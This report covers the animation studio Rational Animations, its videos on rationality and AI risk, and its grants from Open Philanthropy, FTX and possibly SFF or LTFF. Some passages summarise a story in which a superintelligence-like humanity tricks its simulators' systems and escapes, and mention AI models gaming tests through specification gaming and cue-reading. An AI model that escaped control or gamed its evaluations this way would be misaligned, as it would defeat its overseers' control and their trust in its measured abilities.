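# Rational Animations and its funders: the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and Open Philanthropy

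## What is Rational Animations, and what has it produced?

Rational Animations is a YouTube channel that publishes animated videos about rationality, effective altruism (EA) and the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Rationality here means the study of how people can form more accurate beliefs and make better decisions. EA is a movement whose members try to find where a given amount of money or effort does the most good. Emanuele Ascani and Michela Biancini, a couple, started the channel in February 2021. It is now a nonprofit studio with a remote staff, funded mostly by grants.

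### From a couple's project to a studio

Ascani posts on forums under the name Writer, because he writes the scripts. In the spring of 2021 he introduced the channel to readers of the EA Forum and of LessWrong, the rationality community's main discussion site. He wanted to bring both communities' ideas to a wider audience and to run fundraisers for charities if the channel succeeded. He also asked readers to suggest existing essays to animate. He then wrote and narrated everything himself, and an animator made the pictures. He had received a grant from the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund in April and was spending it on the animator's equipment, six months of salary and a new narrator.

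Although the project's purpose was to explain an issue to people outside the field, he promised early on never to advertise LessWrong or the EA Forum aggressively, and to stop posting direct links to them if the channel got big, because a rush of newcomers can ruin a forum. Two years later, he planned to direct keen viewers to the channel's own spaces instead. In *Rational Animations is looking for an AI safety scriptwriter* (2023), he also advertised for someone to run these spaces, including a server on the chat platform Discord, where viewers could join book clubs and weekly meetings and study AI safety properly.

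The team grew quickly between 2022 and 2025. In September 2022, *Rational Animations' Script Writing Contest* (Writer, 2022) offered $5,000 for a script on a topic that matters to the long-term future, and promised that nine animators or an outside studio would turn it into a video. By June 2023, writing was the bottleneck because the channel had only two consistently active writers, and only Ascani took on AI safety. He offered new scriptwriters $50 to $150 an hour. By April 2025, the channel described its team as about 40 artists, writers and "tech dorks", according to the description reproduced in *Rational Animations YouTube Channel Stats* (2025) by the analytics company vidIQ.

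The studio's governance has not kept pace with its growth in staff. The US tax authority settled its tax-exempt status in October 2024, but the board still consisted of three employees, including the founding couple, when Ascani advertised for at least two outside members in *Rational Animations is a 501(c)(3) nonprofit and is looking for board members*. He called the arrangement "not ideal" and wanted directors with no stake in the outcome to decide matters such as staff pay.

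### How the studio makes a video

Every video starts as a script, and some scripts are existing essays that the studio barely changes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and the most influential writer in the rationality community, wrote *The Parable of the Dagger*, and the video's narrator reads it almost word for word. Ascani cut words like "said" and "replied" because viewers can see who is talking. He kept one such phrase, about a jester crying out in horror, partly so that viewers would notice that the story came from a text they could read.

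Original scripts take more rewriting. Matthew Barnett wrote the first draft of *Could a single alien message destroy us*, which is about the danger of merely listening for signals from space. Ascani then restructured it, cutting and adding material, but kept most of the draft.

The script is followed by storyboards (rough sketches of each shot), visual development, animation, and finally editing and compositing, where artists combine the separate layers into a finished picture. The studio listed these stages as services in *Rational Animations offers animation production and writing*, when it opened to outside clients in March 2024. According to Writer, scripts and storyboards go through several rounds of feedback. Errors still get through. When forum readers disputed a technical point in one script, Writer eventually agreed they were broadly right and called it an honest mistake, although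 the script's main author still disagreed.

Animation costs more than filming a presenter because everything on screen has to be designed and drawn, and a late change to the script can mean throwing drawings away. *How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers* (2025), a comparison of channels that explain AI risk, puts the costs of Robert Miles, who explains AI safety on camera, at about $100,000 a year over ten years, a guess based partly on his known grants. Rational Animations confirmed about $4.4 million in grants over roughly four and a half years, or nearly ten times as much per year. Some of that gap reflects the size of the team and its ambitions, so it overstates the added cost of animation.

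### Four videos

On 7 September 2024, Rational Animations released *That Alien Message*, an adaptation of a short story that Yudkowsky published in 2008. Humanity slowly receives bits from space. People work out that the message is a simple language lesson, that its senders are five-dimensional beings less intelligent than humans, and that the human universe is a simulation running on the aliens' computers. Because time runs far faster for the humans, they have what feels like millions of years to study the aliens' communications and technology. They find weaknesses in the aliens' systems, trick those systems into building self-replicating machines, and escape. The viewer is meant to notice that the humans are in the position of a superintelligent AI and the aliens are in ours. According to the forum post *That Alien Message*, Arthur Frost, one of the studio's writers, heavily reworked the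 text, and Yudkowsky reviewed the result.

In a comment beneath Writer's *That Alien Message* (2024), the forum user titotal called it a fun story but "a really bad analogy for AI risk". titotal argued that the humans in the story have a whole universe's worth of computation and can run real physical experiments, whereas an AI has only the hardware that people give it, at least until it has taken over part of the world. This seems right as far as it goes, since the story restricts how much information its humans get from outside but hardly restricts how much they can think. It works better as a picture of how much a fast and patient mind could learn from very little data than as a forecast of how a takeover would happen.

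The second AI video makes its case without a parable. Frost and Andrea Miotti wrote *RA x ControlAI video* (2025), which appeared on 2 May 2025 under the title "What if AI just keeps getting smarter?" They adapted it from *The Compendium*, a long online argument that AI could end humanity. ControlAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, supported the production and gave extensive feedback.

The argument extrapolates from a chart of AI progress. In 2019 the language model GPT-2 could answer short factual questions, by 2022 GPT-3.5 could write stories and simple software, and by 2025 models could pass PhD-level exams. Frost and Miotti extend the trend to artificial general intelligence, which they define as an AI that can do anything a human could do on a computer. That includes designing AI, so from that point AIs can build better AIs and progress accelerates. Copying speeds it up further,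 since a developer can run millions of instances of one system and pass an improvement found by one to all the rest. They expect the trend to end in machines limited only by the laws of physics. Such machines could wipe people out without hating them, as builders do to the ants under a planned skyscraper.

Frost and Miotti also answer two common doubts. The first is that AIs do not really think, and they reply that a chess program beats world champions whether or not it understands chess. The second is that progress will stall, and they reply that people have repeatedly predicted this and been wrong. The last step seems to be the weakest part of the script.

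The script uses the ants to illustrate what indifference would look like. It bases its claim that the machines would be indifferent on the observation that nobody yet knows how to make AIs reliably want what people want. It ends by sending viewers to ControlAI's website. After a reader objected to that, Writer conceded that a general section on what to do would have been more likely to hold up over time than an appeal for one organisation.

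"What a 100-year-old horse teaches us about AI" is a lighter video about Clever Hans, a horse who seemed to do arithmetic for audiences in Germany in the early 1900s but was reading his questioners' unconscious body language. Its lesson is that an AI model can likewise score well on a test by picking up on cues in the questions, without having the ability the test is supposed to measure. The video had 456,000 views on 17 August 2026, according to *Rational Animations YouTube channel analysis*, a report from OutlierKit, which sells YouTube statistics.

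The channel's biggest recent success is "Do they know that we know that they know?", which had 659,000 views on the same date. It is about common knowledge, the situation in which everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. People often need common knowledge to coordinate, because each will act only if sure that the others will too.

### The turn towards AI

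The channel's first animated videos explained Bitcoin, the halo effect (the tendency to credit good-looking people with other virtues) and the planning fallacy (the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take). One early commenter could not tell from the titles what the videos had to do with rationality, and Ascani changed two of the titles. By June 2023 he was telling applicants that AI safety was "becoming" the highest-priority topic.

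Writer's LessWrong posts show the channel's shift towards AI. In the last four months of 2023, he posted videos on eradicating extreme poverty, uploading minds, forecasting, and specification gaming, where an AI satisfies the letter of its instructions but defeats their purpose. He also posted an animation of Yudkowsky's fable about badly phrased wishes. The poverty video came with one of the fundraisers he had planned in 2021. His 2024 videos included one on how people stopped dying of diarrhoea and one on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a neural network. From January to July 2025 he posted six videos, five about AI and one about information that is dangerous to know.

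The channel's AI videos have also widened in scope. *AI could be a tool for global control* (6 December 2025) covers what people might do with AI, rather than rogue machines: cyberattacks on infrastructure, help with biological and chemical weapons, and the concentration of power in a few governments or companies. It also covers accidents. The catalogue as a whole still includes a mix of topics. OutlierKit sorted 48 videos by topic and put 16 under AI safety, though several of the seven it classed as parables, probably including *That Alien Message*, are also about AI.

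### How many people watch

The channel had more than 150,000 subscribers in June 2023. vidIQ counted 351,000 on 21 April 2025, with 22.9 million total views and 46 videos. OutlierKit counted 470,000 on 17 August 2026, with 34.2 million views and 118 videos. Neither company explains its video count, but probably only OutlierKit's includes Shorts, YouTube's format for brief vertical clips. OutlierKit puts the studio's pace at roughly one upload every three months, which is too slow to have added 72 full-length videos in those sixteen months.

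The view totals are easier to compare. The channel gained about 23,000 views a day between the two dates, up from roughly 10,000 a day in the spring of 2025.

However, a large part of the channel's lifetime view total has nothing to do with the animation studio. The most popular video, "epic conway's game of life", is a clip about a mathematical simulation and has 5.5 million views, about 16% of the total. Ascani uploaded it years before Rational Animations existed. He built the project on his old account, which dates from 2011, and left the early videos up because most of his first viewers came from them. The median recent video gets around 240,000 views, according to OutlierKit.

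The channel's latest documented upload dates from about 16 July 2026. It releases a video roughly every three months, so an autumn without a new one would be a somewhat long gap but wouldn't prove that the studio had stopped.

### Why anyone pays for this

Advertising could not support the channel. vidIQ estimated its earnings in April 2025 at between $454 and $1,400 a month, and OutlierKit's estimate for August 2026, which includes sponsorship, is lower, at $70 to $228. Both are guesses from public data, but even $1,400 would pay for only 28 hours of scriptwriting at the lowest rate Ascani offered in 2023.

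Donors who worry about AI risk have their own reasons to cover the difference. Some hope that viewers will change careers. *How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers* reports that three people said they work in AI safety because of Robert Miles's videos. Others care more about politics. ControlAI wants the public to understand extinction risk because it thinks people will then push governments to act. In 2021, a commenter raised an objection with Ascani by quoting Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, who worried that broad outreach is hard to reverse, so a badly communicated message can do harm for years. This concern supports writing scripts carefully at least as much as it supports avoiding outreach, and it may be part of why the studio puts its scripts through so many rounds of feedback.

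The rest of this report deals mainly with three grantmakers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises recommendations for grants, which are funded mainly by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), part of the grantmaking organisation EA Funds, makes grants, many of them small, to reduce long-term risks, and has supported Miles's videos. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is much larger and gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Its grants to Rational Animations are well documented.

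## Did the Survival and Flourishing Fund give money to Rational Animations?

There is no sign that the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave money to Rational Animations. On 16 November 2026, the fund's combined list of grants recommended since 2019 had no entry naming Rational Animations, Ascani or Biancini. The list covers both rounds of 2021, the year the channel started, and runs up to the main round of 2026. The rounds on the list come to about $200 million in expected payouts, based on the totals in the fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* and the figure for 2026.

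The list was still incomplete on that date, because SFF had not yet added the results of three themed rounds it also ran in 2026. It also leaves out at least one older grant, the $460,000 that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) listed for a research group called PIBBSS. The separate tables SFF published for each round from 2022 to 2025 are therefore a useful check, and they don't include the channel either.

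### How SFF chooses its grants

Although most of the money is Tallinn's, other donors have joined some rounds, including Dustin Moskovitz in 2026.

The S-process, short for "Simulation Process", starts with a group of evaluators called Recommenders. There were six in each round of 2023 and twelve in 2024 and 2025. Each Recommender states a marginal value function for each application, which estimates how much good each further sum would do (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). The value usually falls as the sum grows, because the first $100,000 might keep a project running while the third might only pay for a nicer office.

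An algorithm then lets the Recommenders take turns allocating money. On each turn, the money goes to whatever that Recommender values most, given what the others have already allocated. The Recommenders vote on which applications to discuss, debate them, revise their numbers and run the algorithm again. The funder sets a value function for each Recommender, which determines how much of the budget that person directs, and can still change the amounts at the end.

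In an invented example, Ada and Tom have $300,000 to allocate in steps of $100,000. A research lab wants all of it and an animation studio wants $200,000. Ada and Tom score each step as follows.

| Next $100,000 | Ada's score | Tom's score |
|---|---|---|
| Lab, first step | 10 | 7 |
| Lab, second step | 8 | 5 |
| Lab, third step | 6 | 4 |
| Studio, first step | 0 | 9 |
| Studio, second step | 0 | 3 |

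Ada goes first and gives $100,000 to the lab. Tom scores the lab's second step at 5 and the studio's first at 9, so he gives the next $100,000 to the studio. Ada gives the last $100,000 to the lab. The studio gets money even though Ada thinks it deserves none. If SFF averaged the scores instead, the lab's three steps would get 8.5, 6.5 and 5, the studio's first step would get 4.5, and the lab would receive all $300,000.

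But if Ada persuades Tom during the discussion to cut the studio's 9 to a 4, he will prefer the lab's second step, and the studio will get nothing. The studio would also get nothing if the funder let Ada direct the whole $300,000.

SFF aims to fund things that at least one Recommender is excited about, and it warns readers that the results do not represent the group's average opinion. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), for example, Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, got a recommendation of $667,000 although at least two Recommenders wanted to disown it publicly. PIBBSS got $1,014,000, of which three Recommenders in a specialised "Freedom Track" supplied $1,002,000 and the six in the main track only $12,000. Since 2024 SFF has also included a simulated Recommender that uses the average of everyone's values, but in 2025 it directed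 only $3.58 million of the $34.33 million.

This makes the channel's absence from SFF's tables a little more informative than it would be if a committee had to approve grants by majority. If Rational Animations applied, probably no Recommender both ranked it near the top and had enough money to direct. But the tables list only successful applicants, so the absence is equally consistent with Rational Animations never having applied.

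*Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) suggests that Rational Animations did not come close to getting a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) in 2025. It lists the charities that would have received money in SFF's simulation of what the Recommenders would have done with another $5 million or $15 million. Rational Animations, a charity in its own right since October 2024, is not on the list. However, SFF published only suggestions of at least $100,000 or at least a tenth of what the applicant had asked for, so a smaller amount would not appear.

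### Grants that the tables could miss

SFF says its tables for each funding round contain "most" of the final recommendations, and it sometimes adds grants later as details become clear. The PIBBSS omission shows that the tables can be incomplete. Still, the chance of a missing entry is a weak reason to suspect a grant to any particular organisation, and there are more specific ways SFF or Tallinn could have paid the channel.

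Speculation Grants are the most likely gap. These are faster grants that volunteers can make from their own budgets before a round ends. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*, a volunteer's budget later grows or shrinks depending on how highly their grants rate in the S-process. The applicant receives the larger of the Speculation Grant and the round's final recommendation. For example, the 2024 Recommenders settled on $47,000 for AI Safety Info, a website that answers common questions about AI risk, but the site kept the $60,000 Speculation Grant it had already been awarded.

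SFF's round tables show Speculation Grants only for applicants whom the Recommenders went on to support. In 2025, SFF reported $0.59 million of Speculation Grants in excess of its recommendations. Seven organisations in that year's table had Speculation Grants larger than their recommendations, and their excesses add up to $0.59 million, so the figure includes nothing for applicants who were turned down in the round. Some applicants probably did receive Speculation Grants and were then turned down, since SFF now guarantees consideration only to those who have received one. If Rational Animations had been among them, the table would not show its grant.

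SFF publishes Speculation Grants separately, in its *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*, so that is where to look for one. Most of the grants in the 2024 and 2025 tables are for less than $100,000, and many are for $10,000 or $20,000. A grant of that size would have made little difference to a studio with about 40 people.

SFF's Initiative Committee also gives money outside the rounds. It takes no applications and instead approaches people whose work it wants to support. According to SFF's *Initiative Committee* page, Tallinn and two SFF advisers, Andrew Critch and Eric Rogstad, discuss ideas with two to five anonymous voters, who approve or reject each grant. None of the 28 gifts and grants the committee listed for 2024 went to Rational Animations. SFF has listed nothing from the committee for 2025 or 2026, either because the committee made no grants in those years or because SFF has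 not published them.

Tallinn can also give money directly, and SFF's records might not show it. In the second half of 2023, he gave $1 million to Max Tegmark's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology before the funding round had finished. The Recommenders later recommended $223,000. SFF mentioned the $1 million in a note to that round's table, but its combined list shows only the $223,000. If the Recommenders had recommended nothing for Tegmark's group, the table might have had no row for the group and therefore no note about the $1 million.

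A fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives money for a project without charitable status of its own, seems a less promising explanation. Rational Animations could have needed one before October 2024, but using a sponsor would not usually keep a project's name out of SFF's tables, because SFF normally lists the project and the receiving charity in separate columns. Its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists AI Safety Info under its own name, with a charity called Ashgro as the recipient.

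A grant could be missed if the recipient changed its name. The 2025 table lists $100,000 for the Open Memetics Institute, with Sentinel Research as the receiving charity. The combined list has the same sum going to the same charity for Epistemic Garden, which is presumably the same project. But there is no reason to think that Rational Animations ever applied under another name, and a channel with hundreds of thousands of subscribers would have little reason to.

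### Does SFF avoid communication work?

SFF appears willing to fund efforts to explain AI risk to the public, as well as research and policy. In 2022 it recommended $44,000 for the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise public awareness of threats to humanity (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2022). The sums have since become much larger.

SFF recommended $520,000 in 2024, $783,000 in 2025 and $807,000 in 2026 for the Tarbell programme, which supports journalists who cover AI. Of the 2025 sum, $200,000 depended on Tarbell raising money from other donors. The six main-track Recommenders accounted for $507,000 of the 2024 sum. One of them was Benjamin Todd. Three years earlier, a commenter had raised Todd's warning about broad outreach with Ascani. SFF doesn't publish how each Recommender in a track allocated money, so it is unclear whether Todd backed Tarbell.

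AI Safety Info is a closer comparison than Tarbell, because investigating AI companies is different work from animating an argument. It received $99,000 in 2023, under its earlier name of Stampy's AI Safety Info, through Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme with its own evaluators. Tallinn was Lightspeed's largest funder. The programme ran alongside SFF's round in the second half of 2023, and SFF included Lightspeed's $9.62 million in its own announcement at Tallinn's request. The same table lists $97,000 for "Miles AI Safety Info", which probably means Robert Miles, though the label points to the website rather than to his videos. Lightspeed also gave $24,600 to a project labelled "Ward AI Safety Outreach" and $2,200 to a podcast on AI risk.

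Most of these Lightspeed grants are missing from SFF's combined list, so anyone who searched only that list would underestimate how much outreach Tallinn has supported. Rational Animations appears in neither that list nor the full Lightspeed table.

The closest parallel to an animation studio is HitRecord, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt's media company. In 2024 the Initiative Committee gave HitRecord's AI safety project $700,000 and then $500,000, so Tallinn and his advisers do not object in principle to spending more than a million dollars on a media company. The grants are weaker evidence of how the S-process would treat a video channel, because the committee chose HitRecord itself and no Recommender had to rank it against a research lab.

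A more plausible explanation is that SFF's money was less useful to Rational Animations than to others. Recommenders score the value of each additional dollar, so a project with a large budget tends to score lower than an equally good one that is about to run out of money. SFF explicitly took other funding into account in 2023, when it used Lightspeed's decisions in its own round to avoid giving applicants too much. Open Philanthropy had already supported the studio in May 2023 and later added about $3 million over two years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Rational Animations Video Animation Costs*. A well-funded studio also has less reason to fill in another application. This is a guess about motives that nobody at SFF or the studio has confirmed.

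### Could SFF's money have arrived through another fund?

SFF has given money to funds that make their own grants, and one of them could in principle have passed it on to the channel. The most obvious one is the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). *July 2021*, the report by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues on LTFF's grants that month, acknowledged $675,000 from Tallinn through SFF. SFF recommended another $1,417,000 for LTFF in the second half of 2021. In 2023 it recommended $564,000, and Lightspeed added $197,659. The total is about $2.85 million. SFF's combined list has no payment to LTFF after 2023.

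(The combined list gives $692,000 for 2023, which is less than the sum of the SFF and Lightspeed figures. The difference is $69,600, the first of two instalments that Lightspeed awarded. The list seems to leave out first instalments generally, as the same subtraction also works for other organisations in the table.)

This matters only if LTFF paid Rational Animations, which remains unconfirmed. Even if it did, nobody could trace a particular dollar from Tallinn to the studio, because LTFF pools its donations. An accountant could assign each donor a proportional share of every grant, but that would only be a convention.

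Without SFF's money, LTFF would presumably have dropped the applications it liked least, so SFF in effect paid for those. SFF's money may have been decisive for Rational Animations if the channel was near the bottom of LTFF's list, but it made no difference if the channel was near the top, because LTFF would have funded it anyway. LTFF's managers might know where the channel ranked, but it can't be worked out from the published totals.

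SFF's money could also have reached Rational Animations through the EA Infrastructure Fund, which paid Ascani in April 2021. But SFF recommended $699,000 for that fund in the second half of 2021, and the combined list has no earlier grant to it. SFF's money therefore cannot have paid for the equipment and salaries that got the channel started, though it could have contributed to a later grant from the fund.

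## Who has paid for the channel, and how much?

Open Philanthropy is by far the largest known funder of Rational Animations. *How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers* lists $4,395,132 in grants to the channel, a total the channel confirmed in September 2025. Open Philanthropy provided between $2.8 million and $4.3 million of that. The range is wide because public records disagree about the size of its 2024 grant. The only other large funder anyone has named is the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund that depended on the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and collapsed with it in November 2022.

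Open Philanthropy recommends grants and Good Ventures usually pays them, so both organisations publish records. Their records agree on the $1,000,000 grant of May 2023. For the next grant, Good Ventures' *Rational Animations* (2024) gives half of Open Philanthropy's figure in euros.

| Date | Funder | Amount | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | EA Infrastructure Fund | Not confirmed | An animator's equipment and salary, a new narrator | Ascani |
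| November 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $285,000 in two grants | Animation costs | Open Philanthropy |
| May 2022 | FTX Future Fund | $400,000 | Not confirmed | *How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers* |
| May 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $1,000,000 | Animation costs | Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures |
| February 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $2,980,355 or $1,495,355 (a later record has $1,505,355) | Animation costs over two years | Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures |

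### What Open Philanthropy wanted

Open Philanthropy made the first two grants to help grow the community of people who want to reduce global catastrophic risks, such as engineered pandemics and misaligned AI. It had asked outreach projects to apply, apparently through *Open Philanthropy is seeking proposals for outreach projects* (Bergal and Zabel, July 2021). Bergal and Zabel wanted to "draw highly capable people to this work" by paying for ambitious projects that could grow and run for many years. They also thought effective altruism and longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future matters a great deal, could realistically become a routine part of intellectual conversation.

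This is a narrower aim than informing the public. If the goal is to recruit capable people, a video may have been worth the money if it persuades a few good researchers to change careers, but it has achieved little if half a million people enjoy it and forget it. Open Philanthropy also wanted programmes aimed at promising young people, and it counted communicating ideas, research and running organisations among the useful skills they might develop. A YouTube channel can reach such people before they have heard of EA, but most of its viewers will never be candidates for that kind of work.

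Open Philanthropy says all its grants to the channel support animation costs for videos about AI and AI risk, as well as rationality, EA and transformative technology. The description of the 2021 grants also lists AI first, although Ascani didn't tell applicants that AI safety was becoming his top priority until 2023. Open Philanthropy may have prioritized AI before the channel did, or someone may have written the description later. None of the descriptions includes a target for views or subscribers.

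The restriction to animation costs probably made little difference, because most of the money went to animation anyway. During the 2022 scriptwriting contest, a commenter suggested that the prize was too small to attract good writers. Writer replied that he was spending much less on scripts than on animation, and that this would continue as the team grew.

Open Philanthropy has also paid a much larger YouTube channel. Open Philanthropy's *Kurzgesagt* describes a two-year contract worth €2,413,800 ($2,649,936) with Kurzgesagt, a design studio that makes educational videos. The money was for new videos on EA and humanity's long-run future, and for translating existing videos from English into other languages. Claire Zabel, who had co-written the 2021 call for outreach projects, was the grant investigator.

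The 2024 grant to Rational Animations was about 14% larger than the Kurzgesagt contract if it was worth €2,740,000, and 43% smaller if it was worth €1,370,000. Kurzgesagt was already a successful business, and Open Philanthropy was paying it to cover certain topics and reach more languages, whereas Rational Animations could not have kept its studio going without grants.

### Why there are three figures for the 2024 grant

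Open Philanthropy was listing the grant at €2,740,000 ($2,980,355) by May 2024, and its website still showed that amount in October 2025. Good Ventures' record, updated in January 2025, lists €1,370,000 ($1,495,355), also meant to cover two years. Another record, updated in October 2025, lists €1,379,162 ($1,505,355).

No published explanation accounts for the changes. The euro amount fell by exactly half, and the dollar amount fell by exactly $1,485,000, which is slightly less than half. Such a round number suggests that the original dollar figure combined $1,495,355 for one half of the euros with a rounded estimate of $1,485,000 for the other, and that Good Ventures later removed the estimate.

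The October 2025 change also added a round amount, exactly $10,000. The euro figure rose by €9,162, which equals $10,000 at the exchange rate in Good Ventures' record. These changes look deliberate, so a typing error is unlikely.

However, it is unclear from the arithmetic whether Open Philanthropy cancelled the second half, postponed it or found another donor to pay it. Good Ventures announced in 2024 that it would stop funding a handful of "sub-causes", which made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking. There is no evidence that this decision affected Rational Animations, although the timing would fit.

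### Did the channel keep the FTX money?

While waiting for a decision from the FTX Future Fund, Ascani, posting as Writer, complained on the EA Forum that the fund had not contacted him by 20 April as promised and had not answered when he wrote to ask. He later confirmed that the fund had replied and the matter was resolved, which fits a grant dated May 2022.

FTX collapsed six months later. Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022) announced in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* that they could no longer process grants. Rational Animations had probably received its $400,000 by then, since *How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers* counts the sum as money given. But the studio has not publicly confirmed this, and some of the money could have been due in later instalments.

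In an undated comment about possible jobs, Writer warned that the studio had funding "until at least ~ March". He probably meant March 2023, because he mentioned the scriptwriting contest, which opened in September 2022, and had not yet advertised the jobs he announced in June 2023. Open Philanthropy granted the studio $1,000,000 in May 2023.

Even if the studio received all $400,000, it may not have kept the money. When a company goes bankrupt, those managing its affairs can try to repay its creditors by "clawing back" money it gave away before the collapse. Some grantees returned their money. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which supports university research on extinction risks, announced that it had returned all its FTX funds after settlement proceedings.

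It is unknown whether Rational Animations did the same. If it kept the money, it is probably safe from new claims, because the two-year limit for bringing them ran out in November 2024, according to the forum user Molly's post *The FTX Bankruptcy Statute of Limitations Has Expired*. But the expiry wouldn't undo any settlement the studio had already made.

### No sign of a Long-Term Future Fund grant

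There is no known LTFF grant to Rational Animations or its founders, though two connections could lead readers to assume one. LTFF gave about $300,000 over three years to Robert Miles, who also narrates Rational Animations videos. The EA Infrastructure Fund, which supported Ascani in 2021, belongs to the same organisation as LTFF.

No one has shown that the grants to Miles secretly funded the channel either. In a comment on *How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers*, the forum user calebp noted that some of the money wasn't for videos, because Miles had also started or supported other projects that bring people into AI safety.

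LTFF could have made an unpublished grant to the channel, since some of its grants are not public. It has also referred applicants to private donors, whose payments would not count as LTFF grants. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) reports 27 grants that the fund made and two more, totaling $120,000, that it referred to private funders. EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* announces that a new Transformative AI Fund has replaced LTFF, so any future support from that source would come under a different name.

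### Do the grants add up to $4,395,132?

Marcus Abramovitch, who collected the data for *How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers*, first estimated the channel's funding at about $3.5 million. He counted $2.785 million from Open Philanthropy and $400,000 from FTX, then added roughly 10% for donors he might have missed. The Open Philanthropy figure implies about $1.5 million for the 2024 grant. Rational Animations told him that it had spent more and received more grants, for a total of $4,395,132. Abramovitch did not publish a list of the grants behind that total.

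The known grants have four possible totals, depending on the size of the 2024 grant and whether the channel counted the FTX money. These totals exclude the EA Infrastructure Fund's grant because its amount is unconfirmed.

| 2024 grant | FTX money | Sum of known grants | Difference from $4,395,132 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,505,355 | Counted | $3,190,355 | $1,204,777 too little |
| $1,505,355 | Left out | $2,790,355 | $1,604,777 too little |
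| $2,980,355 | Counted | $4,665,355 | $270,223 too much |
| $2,980,355 | Left out | $4,265,355 | $129,777 too little |

The sum comes closest to the total if Open Philanthropy paid the full $2,980,355 and the channel left out the FTX money, perhaps because it had returned it. The EA Infrastructure Fund and a few small donors could plausibly have supplied the remaining $129,777. But nobody has confirmed either assumption, and the first conflicts with the revised records of the 2024 grant. Since there are four possible combinations, it isn't very surprising that one comes fairly close.

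If the channel received both the FTX money and the larger Open Philanthropy grant, the sum is too high, and exchange rates cannot explain the excess. The €2,740,000 would have to have been worth only $2,710,132, or about 99 cents per euro, but the euro stayed above a dollar throughout 2024 and 2025. The sums could still match if part of the grant had not arrived by September 2025, about five months before the two years were up.

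The most recent figure for the 2024 grant seems the safest to use, since it was revised after the award. If that figure is right and the FTX money counts, other funders gave the channel about $1.2 million, more than Open Philanthropy's entire 2023 grant. That money could have come from one donor or from dozens. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's published lists do not account for any of it.

The size of the studio also suggests that it had more to spend than the lower figure. Over 24 months, $1,505,355 comes to about $63,000 a month, or less than $1,600 for each of the roughly 40 people the channel described as its team in April 2025, before any other costs. Even the larger grant would have provided only about $3,100 a month each. This makes another large funder more plausible but doesn't prove there was one, because many of the 40 may have worked part-time or on single videos.

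### Money since the 2024 grant ran out

The 2024 grant covered two years and would have ended around February 2026. There is no known later grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) or anyone else. The channel was still releasing videos in July 2026, so it must have had savings or found other income.

Advertising would have made little difference, since even vidIQ's highest estimate of ad revenue is less than 2% of the nearly $1 million a year the channel had been receiving in grants.

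Paid work for other organisations is a more likely explanation. Rational Animations opened to outside clients on 15 March 2024, a month after the Open Philanthropy grant, and its services included turning research into explainers, stories or screenplays. The income from this work is not public.

ControlAI supported the 2025 video "What if AI just keeps getting smarter?", possibly with money, but neither the form nor the amount of the support is public. If ControlAI paid a fee, the studio might not have counted it as a grant, in which case the fee would be in addition to the $4,395,132.

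Donations are another possible source. Since October 2024, the studio's charitable status has let American donors deduct their gifts from their taxes. Ascani had looked for supporters outside the big foundations before that, and Writer's forum profile links to a page on Impact Markets, a site meant to connect projects with donors. There is no public figure for what the studio has raised from individuals.

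## Was the money well spent?

Donors got less viewing time for their money from Rational Animations than from most similar channels, but more than they would have got by buying adverts. Nobody seems to have measured whether its videos changed anyone's beliefs or career, so those effects are much harder to judge.

The main public estimate is *How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers*, which Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen published in September 2025. Chen helps run Manifund, a site where donors fund projects, and Abramovitch directs some of its grants. In his introduction, Chen explained that AI safety videos were among Manifund's most popular projects and that he wanted to know what they achieved before pushing further in that direction. He therefore had some interest in finding videos cost-effective, but no obvious reason to underrate Rational Animations in particular.

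### How the study scores a channel

Abramovitch wrote a script that collected the views and length of every video on a channel. He assumed that people watch 33% of a video on average, unless the creator sent him real figures. He then divided total viewing time by the channel's net costs, which included unpaid work at its market rate and subtracted income from adverts and sponsors.

The last step adjusts for quality:

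Quality-adjusted viewer-minutes (QAVM) = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

Qa is the quality of the audience. A random person on Earth scores 1, and people score higher if they have more influence or are at a turning point in their careers. Qf is the fidelity of the message, which covers both its importance and how well it comes across, relative to an average Robert Miles video. If you would trade three minutes of another video for one minute of Miles, the other video scores a third. Qm measures how closely the message matches the one you most want people to hear, from -1 to 1.

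Suppose a ten-minute video gets 300,000 views and the average viewer watches 33% of it. That is 990,000 viewer-minutes. Multiplying by an audience score of 4, a fidelity score of 0.5 and a message score of 0.8 gives about 1.6 million QAVM.

These scores are personal judgments, and Abramovitch invited readers to substitute their own. Some of the arbitrary choices don't affect the ranking. For example, one reader wanted to use Anthropic's videos as the benchmark instead of Miles's, which would multiply every channel's score by the same number.

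### Eighth place

Rational Animations ranked eighth of about ten channels in viewer-minutes per dollar, both before and after the quality adjustment. Abramovitch attributed this to the channel having spent more than all the others combined.

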